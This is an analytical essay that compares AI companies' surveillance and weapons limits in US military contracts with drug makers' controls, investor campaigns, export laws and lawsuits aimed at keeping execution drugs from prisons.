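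OpenAI strengthened its terms on surveillance within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, with the limits set by existing law. On 2 March the company announced new wording that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government buys. This closes much of the gap Amodei had complained about. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a separate agreement. But the new terms cover only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and agencies that target foreigners often collect Americans' data incidentally. Warren asked the department whether its AI contracts allow such incidental collection.

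Google's Pentagon contract says the company's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which quotes The Information's report. The contract mentions target selection, which the extracts from OpenAI's contract do not. But "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's surveillance clause, and Google gave up any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

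A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against these uses without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who opposed the deal, called the contract's limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His reading seems fair based on the leaked wording, although the full contract could contain terms that outsiders have not seen.

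Google may have more technical control than Anthropic did. Leigh Palmer announced in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (May 2025) that the company's Gemini models were available for Secret and Top Secret work on an isolated platform "physically located and managed by Google". Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026) reports that the later negotiations covered new hardware for the same platform. If Google's staff run the machines, they might be able to see how much the department uses Gemini, or switch it off. But Palmer also wrote that agencies could host and control the infrastructure themselves, so it is unclear who would have that control. Google would also find it hard to justify switching Gemini off after signing away its veto.

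Google also sells a portable appliance for field use that can stay disconnected indefinitely. Palmer listed speech recognition, translation and text recognition among its functions, but not Gemini. A full language model on such an appliance would be about as far from its maker's control as a drug already in a prison's stock.

**xAI.** The defence official told Axios that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic refused. Whether xAI kept any safeguards of its own in classified systems is not public.

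On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives "lawful operational use" as the standard and mentions no safeguards. Warren wrote in July that Congress had not received the terms, and asked whether all eight companies had signed the same terms and whether OpenAI's still matched those of February. Her question matters particularly for OpenAI because its published account predates the May agreements, which cover two tiers of classified network. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that special versions of ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, were available for sensitive but unclassified military work. The ChatGPT version keeps its data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on that data.

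### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier that hosts its own product can switch it off while a customer is using it, which no drug maker can do. Microsoft did this to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. The service was mainly cloud storage, with some AI tools, but the case is the clearest example so far of a technology company withdrawing a product from a government over surveillance.

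Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) describes as a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries The Guardian's report, says the project grew out of a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The archive, in a data centre in the Netherlands, reached as much as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

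Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Employees and outsiders had for months raised concerns about its work for the Israeli military, so the company interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supplied. But the recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud, so this explanation did not apply to them.

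Journalists at The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call exposed the archive on 6 August. Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the new inquiry had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had disabled the subscriptions involved.

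Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the investigators worked from the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the customer's files. A drug manufacturer can similarly trace a sale through a wholesaler's chargeback claims. Microsoft's records could show that the ministry was using a lot of storage in a particular country, but not what it stored there. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

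Some Microsoft staff may have known more than its managers did. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and the unit worked together on the plan to move intelligence material to Azure. In its final report, Microsoft announced a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some foreign markets. It did not say that clearances had kept information from its managers, but an employee with a clearance may see how a customer uses a product and have no right to report it to headquarters. OpenAI's plan depends partly on cleared employees. To serve as a check, they would need permission to report what they see to at least one person at the company who can act on it.

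The unit appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted, so the withdrawal affected the data less than the service. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud company. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, cites press reports of a planned move to a competitor and does not claim that the company prevented it. Microsoft continued to sell the ministry other services, including cybersecurity and AI translation.

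Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as a private "kill switch" on a state surveillance programme. The decision did stop the unit from using Microsoft's own service, but the unit had time to copy its data first.

### Where the vial comparison holds

These cases give different answers to the questions about whether a supplier can see the final use, stop it and avoid being replaced.

A lab that hosts a model on its own servers has the records it needs to detect forbidden use, but it may have promised not to read them. Microsoft learned from journalists about the archive in its own data centre because it had promised not to look at the contents. A lab could reserve the right to inspect traffic, as Anthropic does on its commercial service, but a government may be less willing to buy on those terms. A lab also learns much less than a drug maker does from knowing who the buyer is, since the same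 intelligence agency may use one model for foreign analysis, which the lab allows, and for domestic surveillance, which it does not.

Once a lab finds out about a prohibited use, it can stop future requests by closing the hosted account. But the government keeps whatever the model has already produced, as Unit 8200 apparently kept its recordings.

Once its model is on an isolated network, a lab is in much the same position as a drug maker after delivery. Anthropic could ask the department to delete a copy of Claude, but could not check that it had. The lab's best chance to prevent a forbidden use comes before it hands over the model, when it can refuse to deliver, insist on a contract with a partner it trusts, or train the model to refuse. OpenAI's arrangement, if it works as described, would keep some control after delivery, even on a classified network, because the company would still be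 running part of the system.

Neither kind of control makes a supplier hard to replace. Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud company in mind within weeks, and the Department of War had an agreement with xAI before it broke with Anthropic. Technical control may even give a government a reason to look elsewhere, since a customer that fears a kill switch will tend to prefer a supplier without one. Such a customer would probably want terms like Google's, which reportedly let the government ask for changes to the filters and give Google no veto.

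## Who pushed the suppliers: export laws, campaigners, investors and staff

Hospira said it had never condoned the use of its thiopental in executions, but it gave up the drug only when a foreign government wanted to hold it responsible for where each vial ended up. Lundbeck and the US generic drug maker Mylan also changed how they sold their drugs only after outsiders pressured them.

### Italy's demand on Hospira

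Hospira needed Italy's cooperation because its Italian plant was the only viable place to make thiopental, a spokesman said in the Associated Press' *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (2011). The drug had been scarce since the previous spring, when Ohio almost ran out before an execution.

The Community of Sant'Egidio, a lay Catholic movement in Rome that campaigns against the death penalty, took the matter up with Hospira's Italian subsidiary. Those talks led to meetings with the foreign minister and the health ministry, and to an agreement that the plant could make thiopental only for medical treatment. According to the company's statement of 21 January, reprinted in *Hospira To Stop Manufacturing Sodium Thiopental* (2011), Italy wanted Hospira to "control the product all the way to the ultimate end user". After consulting its wholesalers, Hospira concluded that it could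 not keep the drug from prisons. It feared that Italy would hold it liable if any was diverted, so it left the market.

Hospitals as well as prisons lost Hospira's thiopental. A system like the one Lundbeck built that summer might have kept hospitals supplied, but it probably would not have satisfied Italy, since Lundbeck admitted that it could not guarantee its system would work. Hospira also had little reason to fight for the drug because it earned so little from it.

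### British and EU export licences

When Hospira's thiopental ran short, some states bought the drug in Britain. Arizona bought from Dream Pharma, a tiny company that worked from the offices of a London driving school, according to *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions* (Ward, 2014).

In October 2010 lawyers for a prisoner on death row in Tennessee asked Britain's business secretary, Vince Cable, to control exports of thiopental to the United States. He declined at first because he did not want to delay a medicine that patients might need. The lawyers went to court. According to Hansard (2011), the official record of Parliament, the case revealed that US law did not then allow imports of thiopental for medical purposes and that American doctors had almost stopped using it. This removed Cable's objection, and the control took effect on 30 November. In April 2011,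 after a request from Reprieve, the government extended the control to pentobarbital, potassium chloride and the paralytic pancuronium bromide.

Exporting a controlled drug to the United States without a licence is a crime. Under the 2011 order, officials refuse a licence if the stated use is execution or if they see an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the drug for use in executions. The order also covers thiopental sent through a third country if the exporter knows its final destination is the United States.

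Officials consulted manufacturers, trade associations and wholesalers and found no medical exports of the drugs to the United States, so these controls cost British companies nothing. The controls did not restrict exports to other countries, since hospitals in some developing countries still relied on thiopental.

An exporter could still have sent the drugs through another EU country, so a British minister, Prisk, asked the European Commission in April 2011 for an EU-wide export control (*Export of Drugs to the United States*). The EU agreed that December and added a class of barbiturates that includes thiopental and pentobarbital to its existing rules on trade in instruments of torture (UK government, *New export control of Propofol announced*).

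Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/125* (2019), a general authorisation covers shipments to countries that have abolished the death penalty for all crimes and confirmed this in an international commitment. To ship to a country such as the United States, the exporter must apply to its own national authority, which must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the drug might be used in an execution. The exporter has to show who will use the drug and for what. If it cannot, the authority must assume that those grounds exist.

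When a manufacturer sells to a distributor, the authority examines their contract. If the distributor has made a binding promise to keep the drug out of executions, the manufacturer can get a single licence lasting one to three years. So a European maker of barbiturates needs contracts like Lundbeck's before it can sell through an American wholesaler, whatever its managers think about capital punishment. The rule also protects a careful company from a careless European rival, because both need the licence.

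The EU's export controls have two large gaps. First, the EU can list a drug only after a country has used it in an execution or approved it for one, so the law always lags behind the states' choice of drugs. The 2019 list contained only barbiturates, although states had by then used midazolam and several paralytics. Second, export laws don't apply to drugs that are never exported. Lundbeck was a Danish company, but it made its pentobarbital in Kansas. Death Penalty News (2011) reported that nobody expected Denmark to step in, and that opponents of the death penalty hoped Lundbeck's shareholders would act instead.

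Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, argue that European governments, more than the ethics of the drug industry, were the "true change agents" behind the shortage. That fits thiopental well, since pressure from Italy led the only US maker to leave the market and Britain cut off a replacement source. It fits pentobarbital less well, because Lundbeck began reviewing every order five months before the EU introduced its export control in December 2011.

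### How Missouri gave up propofol

Europe's strongest influence on an American state came from the prospect of an EU export control on propofol, the anaesthetic that Missouri had chosen in May 2012 for its executions. The EU's rules did not cover propofol because it is not a barbiturate, though Britain added its own control that July. But about 85% of the US supply was made in Europe by the German company Fresenius Kabi, and doctors used the drug in some 95% of operations that needed an anaesthetic.

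Fresenius Kabi first tried to keep propofol out of executions by contract. In August 2012 it cut its US propofol distributors to 14 and barred them from selling to prison departments, according to St. Louis Public Radio (2013). The next month one distributor, Morris & Dickson of Louisiana, sent Missouri's prisons a carton of 20 vials by mistake. It asked for the vials back, and a salesperson spent a day at the prison in Bonne Terre pleading with officials. Fierce Pharma's *Fresenius punished distributor for selling its drug for executions* reports that the manufacturer withheld propofol from Morris & Dickson from November until mid-March. Missouri kept the vials for about a year.

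Missouri backed down once its plan to use propofol in executions threatened hospitals' supply of the drug. On 30 September 2013 Germany's human rights commissioner, Markus Löning, wrote to Governor Jay Nixon that an execution with propofol would "almost certainly lead to strict export controls" and a severe shortage in American hospitals. Doctors also wrote to Nixon, including the dean of the medical school at Washington University in St. Louis, who said that his physicians had performed 53,733 surgeries the year before, that nearly all of them required propofol for anaesthesia, and that the drug had no acceptable substitute.

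On 7 October Nixon still said that the executions would go ahead unless a court stopped them. Two days later the prison department agreed to return the 20 vials, but the state still had other propofol, made by Hospira in the United States. It had bought this in June for a little over $2,000 from a distributor that Hospira had not authorised. Fresenius Kabi warned that it would make no difference to the EU whose propofol Missouri used. Nixon then called off the execution planned for 23 October.

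Nixon supported the death penalty, but said afterwards that "the public health side" had convinced him that the state needed to change. The letters his office released support his explanation. Associated Press' *Missouri Gov. Nixon received health concerns over execution drug* (2013) describes many that took little position on capital punishment and focused on the supply of propofol. A complete export ban was never very likely, because the EU's rules are not meant to restrict medical trade. But licence checks could have delayed shipments of a drug that operating theatres use all day, and a governor would have had to explain the cancelled operations.

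Missouri gave up the drug and switched to another. On 22 October the Missouri Department of Corrections (2013) announced that it would use pentobarbital from a compounding pharmacy. It kept 20 November as the date of its next execution.

### How Reprieve worked

Reprieve put pressure on governments, manufacturers and investors at the same time. It asked British ministers for the export controls on three drugs in 2011 and on propofol in 2012. It offered manufacturers confidential advice and ready-made designs for restricted distribution. It also warned them about the risks of doing nothing, such as the lawsuit Hospira faced from the family of Dennis McGuire, a prisoner who gasped and convulsed during his execution in Ohio in 2014.

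To apply that pressure, the charity Reprieve had to know which company to approach, but states often hid their suppliers. In at least one case, it could narrow the possibilities by elimination. Alabama named the paralytic rocuronium bromide in a new protocol in 2014. Reprieve said that every US-approved maker of the drug except Mylan had already restricted its sales, which made Mylan the obvious source for prisons.

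This method identifies a likely supplier but doesn't prove that the company supplied the drug. The Star (2015) found no evidence that Mylan had sold the drug directly to Alabama. Mylan could fairly complain that campaigners were punishing it for a sale it might never have made. But Reprieve was asking for controls on future sales, and to justify those it needed to show only that nothing stopped a prison from buying the drug.

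### What investors achieved

In May 2011 the Danish pension fund Unipension sold all its Lundbeck shares, worth 40 million kroner (€5.4 million). The fund said Lundbeck had failed to "engage in a genuine dialogue" about preventing misuse of its products, according to *Major investor dumps Lundbeck shares* (2011). ATP, Denmark's largest pension fund, kept its shares and asked for talks. Lundbeck announced its new distribution system in early July.

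People involved disagree about how much the investors mattered. Maya Foa of Reprieve told IPE, a magazine for pension funds, that they were "a crucial factor". She had an interest in saying so, since she wanted other companies to fear the same treatment. A Lundbeck official replied that the decision had "nothing to do with the way foreign investors have reacted". But the investors who had pressed the company were Danish, and he accepted that Lundbeck took account of their views. ATP's portfolio manager would not guess how much the investors mattered. The sale did not change Lundbeck's position immediately, since the company was still ruling out new controls on 1 June.

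A later case involving Hospira allows a rough comparison between selling shares and keeping them to negotiate. Lægernes Pensionskasse, a pension fund for Danish doctors, repeatedly asked Hospira about the use of its potassium chloride in executions and got no answer. In March 2013 it sold its shares, worth 48 million kroner (€6.4 million). The Dutch civil service fund ABP held only €4 million in shares but kept negotiating through its asset manager, and Hospira then agreed to stop supplying the drug to prisons. IPE reported that the Danish fund's chief executive called the news "surprising". ABP credited its own patience, though the recent Danish sale may have helped its case.

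Mylan held out longer. The German asset manager DJE Kapital sold its shares in the company in September 2014, after Reprieve told it about Alabama's plans. DJE's managing director said that clients would object to finding such a company in their portfolios. NBC News valued the shares at $70 million in *Drug maker Mylan takes $70 million hit in battle over lethal injection*, while The Star put them at $60 million. Mylan did not lose that money, because DJE sold the shares to other investors, so the "hit" in NBC's title overstates the damage. The sum was also small for a company that had just agreed to pay $5.3 billion for part of another drug maker. A sale of this size hurts a company mainly through bad publicity and the risk that bigger funds will also sell.

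ABP also cut its stake in Mylan, from €25 million to €9 million in a year, while it argued with the company. It sold the rest after learning that a Virginia prison stocked Mylan's rocuronium, according to Fierce Pharma's *Dutch pension fund pulls out of Mylan amid death penalty drug concerns*. On 30 September 2015, a year after DJE's sale, Mylan (2015) announced that it had limited certain products to selected customers, who could not resell them to prisons for executions. It threatened to cut off any customer that broke the rule, and did not mention investors in the statement.

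All three companies eventually did what the investors wanted, but journalists and Reprieve were also pressing them in the same months. Investors probably had some effect because the sums were small and the companies had so little to lose by agreeing.

### The proposals that never reached a vote

American investors tried a more formal route, the shareholder proposal. A proposal can embarrass a company even if it loses, because every shareholder sees it in the voting papers. But an SEC rule lets a company leave out a proposal that concerns its "ordinary business operations", unless it focuses on a social question important enough to go beyond daily management. At the time, a company that wanted to use this rule asked the SEC's staff whether they objected.

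In November 2015, two months after Pfizer bought Hospira, the New York State Common Retirement Fund filed a proposal asking Pfizer to report on how it would find and fix the flaws in its distribution system. Arkansas had obtained potassium chloride with a Hospira label that June, despite Hospira's promises. In correspondence that the SEC (2016) published, the fund argued that it was only asking why Pfizer's own policy was not working, not telling Pfizer what to sell.

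Pfizer answered that deciding how to distribute its products was the essence of ordinary business. It also said that it had already done what the fund asked, and that lethal injection had not been a "consistent or sustained topic of widespread public debate". The last claim is hard to believe, because the Supreme Court had decided *Glossip* six months earlier and botched executions had made national news the year before that. The SEC's staff did not need to accept that claim to side with Pfizer. On 1 March 2016 they told the company that it could omit the proposal because it related to "the sale or distribution of its products".

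The fund tried again with McKesson in 2017. This time it asked how the wholesaler kept restricted drugs from prisons, how it audited its controls and what it told manufacturers about them. The fund's lawyer argued that contracts were only "words on paper" unless someone checked them. McKesson's new lawsuit against Arkansas, over vecuronium the state had obtained from it, showed why. McKesson said in that lawsuit that it faced "grave reputational harm", and the lawyer pointed out that companies do not usually describe ordinary business this way. He also cited the $150 million that McKesson had agreed to pay that January over its failure to report suspicious orders of painkillers.

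McKesson responded that if the fund was also worried about opioids, its proposal was about distribution in general. The company also relied on the Pfizer letter. On 1 June 2017 the SEC staff sided with McKesson for the same reason as before, according to the published SEC file. The staff's letters are informal opinions, and only a court can decide whether a company has to include a proposal.

Pfizer announced its new controls on 13 May 2016, ten weeks after the SEC allowed it to disregard the fund's proposal. No public document links the two events, but Healthcare Packaging dates Pfizer's paper on the controls to 28 March, less than four weeks after the SEC's letter. The policy that Pfizer had defended to the SEC stopped direct sales to prison hospitals. The new one also covered resale, which was roughly the change the fund had wanted. But Pfizer had other reasons to act. It had recently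 taken over Hospira's products, it was talking to Reprieve, and the Arkansas purchase had publicly exposed the weakness before the fund filed anything. The proposal may have helped bring the problem to the attention of Pfizer's senior managers, but the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### Staff and investors at AI companies

Employees played no visible part in the decisions at Lundbeck, Hospira or Mylan. They have more influence at AI labs, which depend on researchers who can often find work at a competitor. After staff protests in 2018, for example, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

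In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They did this even though their employers stood to gain customers in the short term from Anthropic's exclusion. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief. The court ruled for the government, and by the end of April Google had signed an agreement for classified work. The Google employees who signed the brief showed that they disagreed with the government's treatment of a rival, but they did not stop their own company from taking the work.

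Some investors also backed Anthropic in court. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Candide Group joined a brief in March, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition that organises shareholder campaigns, joined them in April. They were defending a company that had already refused, whereas the Danish and German funds had tried to make reluctant companies refuse. The court's decision depended on the defence secretary's legal powers, which investors could do little to change.

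Investors in Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft can try a shareholder proposal, as New York's fund did, but the drug cases suggest that they should word it carefully. A request for a report on one military contract looks a lot like a question about "the sale or distribution of particular products", the ground on which McKesson won. New York's lawyers cited a March 2015 decision in which the SEC's staff refused to let Amazon omit a request for a report on human rights risks across its whole business, including the use of its products. A broad request like that has a stronger case for a place on the ballot, but it also lets the company answer in generalities.

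Winning the vote is even harder. Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes, so outside shareholders have little chance of passing a proposal the founders oppose. The New York proposals were also only requests for information, which a board could have met with a bland report.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Until Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, an ordinary pension fund that disliked the company's choices had no shares to sell and no way to put a question to an annual shareholder vote. Shareholders can now do both. Some may press the company to keep its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while others may press it to drop them and end its conflict with the government.

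The second group has a stronger financial argument than anyone had at Lundbeck. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government's measures could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. That would be a large loss for its new shareholders and for managers who own shares, whereas refusing to supply executions cost drug makers' shareholders almost nothing.

Anthropic's legal form gives its board some protection against investors who complain that a refusal is too expensive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, and they can cite that purpose in reply. Before the listing, the company had also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in it, the power to choose some of its directors. Neither arrangement obliges the board to keep the two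 limits. Directors could decide in good faith that helping the military on whatever terms it sets serves the public better.

### Could a foreign export law do the same for AI?

Europe could threaten Missouri with export controls because it made most of America's propofol. The models that the Department of War wants come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, American companies that can supply their own government without exporting anything. A European export licence rule would not restrict those sales, just as a Danish one could not have restricted sales within America from Lundbeck's plant in Kansas.

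The nearest existing law is the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It requires licences for exports of some surveillance technology, and a 2026 European Commission report gives these controls particular attention. Member states do enforce the regulation, and reported 270 infringements across all dual-use goods in 2024, up from 192 the year before. It might stop a European company from selling an AI surveillance tool to a foreign police force. European governments may also have some say over services that run on their territory, as Microsoft's storage for Unit 8200 did in the Netherlands, but they have none over a classified network in the United States.

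Europe has leverage over AI further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a threat to withhold them would worry Washington as the propofol letter worried Missouri. But chips have even more uses than propofol, and a chipmaker cannot guarantee which models will eventually run on its products. The legal basis for controls is also weaker. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids the death penalty, so the drug controls served a purpose that all member states shared. The Charter has no such ban on autonomous weapons, and European armies may want to buy AI for some of the same tasks.

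## When suppliers sued states to get drugs back

Contracts, export licences and investor pressure work before a prison has the drug. Once a state has it and refuses to give it back, the supplier can only go to court. Three suppliers sued in 2017 and 2018, starting with the wholesaler McKesson. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Arkansas executions* calls McKesson the first private company in US history to sue a death-penalty state over the misuse of its products in executions.

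All three needed a court order within days, because a state cannot return a drug it has already used. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which briefly keeps things as they are, or a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. Before granting either, the judge considers how likely the company is to win, whether it faces "irreparable" harm that money could not compensate for later, how much the order would hurt the state, and the public interest.

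### McKesson v. Arkansas

McKesson's complaint, which is in the SEC file, describes how the company tried to get vecuronium back from Arkansas before suing. The state had ordered the drug on a prison doctor's licence in 2016. The prison department's deputy director, Rory Griffin, said he had set the vials aside for return. McKesson refunded the full price on 27 July 2016 and sent a prepaid shipping label. A week later Griffin reported that the department's director, Wendy Kelley, would return the vials only if McKesson supplied another drug for executions, and the department kept both the vials and the refund.

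McKesson sued on 14 April 2017, days before the first of the eight executions that Arkansas had scheduled. It made five legal claims:

- **Misrepresentation.** Arkansas doctors may prescribe dangerous drugs only for legitimate medical purposes, so an order on a doctor's licence implied a medical use. McKesson asked the court to cancel the sale.
- **Mistake.** McKesson's salesman had sold a drug he was not allowed to sell to a prison, and the department knew it.
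- **Recovery of property**, which lawyers call replevin. McKesson said it still owned the vials.
- **Unjust enrichment.** The department could not fairly keep both the drug and the money.
- **Unlawful taking.** The state had taken private property without paying for it.

McKesson asked for no damages and stressed that its suit would cost Arkansas nothing, probably because states are often immune from claims for money. The company said the harm was to its reputation, and that manufacturers might stop doing business with a wholesaler whose products were used in executions.

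A county judge granted a restraining order the same day without hearing from the state. The judge reasoned that Arkansas could buy a replacement later, whereas McKesson could not recover vials once the state had used them. But Arkansas was struggling to buy a paralytic and might not have been able to replace the drug. The next day McKesson withdrew its request because another court had halted the executions on separate grounds. It filed again on 18 April, and the case went to a new judge, Alice Gray.

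At the hearing on 19 April, Griffin testified that he had told the salesman, Tim Jenkins, what the drug was for. Jenkins denied it. The text messages on Jenkins's phone did not mention executions, and Griffin had not kept his own. A week earlier, in a case brought by the prisoners, Griffin had testified that he knew McKesson's policy forbade the sale and that Jenkins was making a mistake. Kelley told Gray that her department tried to leave as little paper trail as possible when it bought execution drugs. Gray barred the state from using the vials, which blocked all the remaining executions.

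The Arkansas Supreme Court suspended her order after one day, on 20 April, and McKesson (2017) said that it had done all it could "at this time" to recover its product. Arkansas executed Ledell Lee that night and three more men before the end of the month. According to the Portland Press Herald, the state used McKesson's vecuronium on all four.

The suit continued over the remaining vials. In July a lawyer for the state told Gray that the state was immune, and that McKesson "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction". The argument that the sale was complete is hard to reconcile with the refund, which the department had accepted on the understanding that it would return the drug. Gray refused to dismiss the case.

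Arkansas's immunity argument became much stronger in January 2018, when a majority of the state supreme court revived a strict reading of the Arkansas constitution. Kemp (2018) wrote the majority opinion in the overtime-pay case, *Board of Trustees of the University of Arkansas v. Andrews*. Under the clause at issue, the state "shall never be made defendant in any of her courts" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *High court affirms state's immunity*). McKesson could still have argued, as it had alleged from the start, that Griffin had acted in bad faith and beyond his authority.

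The court never decided whether that was enough. On 26 April 2018, it dismissed the case at both sides' request because the remaining vecuronium had expired. In *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc*, Justice Womack (2018) agreed with the dismissal but criticised Gray for granting the injunction before deciding whether the case belonged in her county. No court gave a final ruling on who owned the vials.

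### Alvogen v. Nevada

Nevada planned to execute Scott Dozier on 11 July 2018. Dozier, a convicted murderer, had given up his appeals and asked to die. The state's stock of diazepam had expired, so in May the prison department ordered midazolam from Cardinal Health, its usual medical supplier. The midazolam turned out to come from Alvogen, a maker of generic drugs that had started selling it the previous August and had written to states objecting to its use in executions.

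Alvogen learned of the purchase only because the American Civil Liberties Union of Nevada sued for the state's records and a judge ordered their release days before the scheduled execution. The company sued on 10 July, alleging that Nevada had obtained the drug "by subterfuge", according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2018). The next morning Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the drug, so the execution could not go ahead.

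Alvogen's claim to the drug was harder to make than McKesson's. McKesson had sold its vials directly to the prison, so it could ask a court to undo the sale. Alvogen had sold nothing to Nevada, which bought the midazolam from Cardinal Health. Alvogen argued that its restrictions still applied to the drug after that resale, so the prison had never fully owned it.

Nevada's lawyers replied in *Petition to Dissolve Stay of Execution Under NRS 176.492* (Laxalt, McDermott and Smith, 2018) that a seller can attach lasting restrictions to land but not to ordinary goods. They relied on a 1901 Massachusetts case about a medicine called Phenyo-Caffein. Its maker required buyers not to resell it below a set price, and tried to enforce the rule against a company that had not bought the medicine directly from it. The court held that the maker could sue only the buyers who had agreed to the rule. By that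 reasoning, Alvogen could sue Cardinal Health if Cardinal had broken a contract, but it could not sue Nevada. The precedent weakens Alvogen's case because the Massachusetts company had also known about the restriction and still was not bound by it.

Alvogen based part of its case on criminal laws against obtaining controlled substances by deceit, but Nevada said only public officials could enforce those laws. Nevada also argued that state law allows a court to stay an execution in just six circumstances, and that a drug company's lawsuit is not one of them. Gonzalez answered that she was not ruling on the execution, but on Alvogen's "right to decide not to do business with someone, including the government". Local prosecutors went further than the state's lawyers and argued that Nevada would be immune even if it had used subterfuge, according to The Nevada Independent's *Officials warn that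 expiring drugs means Dozier execution must take place*.

Hikma and Sandoz, which made the other two drugs in the protocol, joined the case. After several days of evidence, Gonzalez issued a preliminary injunction on 28 September. The Death Penalty Information Center (2018) reports that she found the state had acted in bad faith. The prisons' pharmacy director, Linda Fox, had sworn in response to Alvogen's objections, then offered to order more midazolam because she was "certain" the supplier would cut her off once the press found out. Gonzalez also accepted that an execution would damage the companies' reputations and cost them sales, investors and recruits.

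Only Alvogen won. Gonzalez said she was "disturbed" by how Nevada had acquired the other two drugs. But Hikma's and Sandoz's public objections to executions were not enough, because neither company had shown that it had sales controls in place with Cardinal Health when the state bought its drug.

Alvogen's controls may have been weaker than the injunction suggests. According to Laxalt and his colleagues, an Alvogen vice-president swore that the company's contract with Cardinal Health did not restrict midazolam sales until 28 May, almost three weeks after Nevada's first order. After hearing more evidence, Gonzalez found that the contract did bar sales for executions. Alvogen also alleged that Nevada placed another order on 29 May, a day after the new terms took effect, which might partly explain why the sworn statement and the finding differ.

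The Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmaker Sues Nebraska, as 15 Death-Penalty States Oppose Ruling* (2018) reports that fifteen states opposed Gonzalez's July order. The Nevada Supreme Court never decided whether she was right. Dozier killed himself while the appeals were pending, and in October 2019 the court lifted the injunction as moot in *State Vs. Alvogen, Inc* (2019), because no execution was scheduled and the midazolam would expire in January. Alvogen could have asked for another injunction if the state had set an execution date.

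The two sides settled in April 2020. Nevada returned the expired drugs to all three companies in exchange for a refund, including Hikma and Sandoz, which had lost in 2018. Nevada's attorney general, Aaron Ford, acknowledged that the state no longer had the drugs for an execution, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Drugmakers Drop Lawsuit as Nevada Returns Unused Execution Drugs* (2020).

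### Fresenius Kabi v. Nebraska

Fresenius Kabi sued Nebraska in federal court on 7 August 2018, a week before the state was due to execute Carey Dean Moore. The company suspected it had made Nebraska's potassium chloride and cisatracurium, a paralytic. Its contracts barred distributors from selling these drugs to prisons, so it argued that the state must have obtained them improperly. It asked the court to impound the drugs.

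Nebraska would not say where it had got its execution drugs. Mark Christensen, a lawyer for the drug maker Fresenius Kabi, said that officials had ignored repeated questions. "If they're not our drugs, tell us," he told the court, according to Courthouse News Service. The state answered that the company could not show any harm to its reputation while the source was secret. MPR News' *Nebraska carries out 1st execution using fentanyl* (2018) reports that the state's lawyers also pointed out that only the lawsuit had publicly linked Fresenius Kabi to the drugs.

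Judge Richard Kopf refused to intervene on 10 August. He called the alleged harm "far too speculative" and held that the public interest outweighed the company's interest. Nebraska's legislature had abolished the death penalty and the voters had brought it back, which Kopf described as the democratic process working as intended. Moore had also said he wanted the sentence carried out. The potassium chloride would expire on 31 August, and the prisons' director, Scott Frakes, told the court that impounding the drugs would probably turn Moore's sentence into life imprisonment (*Federal lethal injection lawsuit becomes a showdown over future Nebraska executions*, from Nebraska Public Media).

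The Eighth Circuit upheld the decision three days later in *Fresenius Kabi USA, LLC v. State of Nebraska* (2018). The judges accepted that the company took no position on capital punishment, but held that the lack of irreparable harm was enough to deny its request. Nebraska executed Moore on 14 August. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Fresenius Kabi dropped the suit two weeks later, after presenting evidence that it had made at least one of the drugs.

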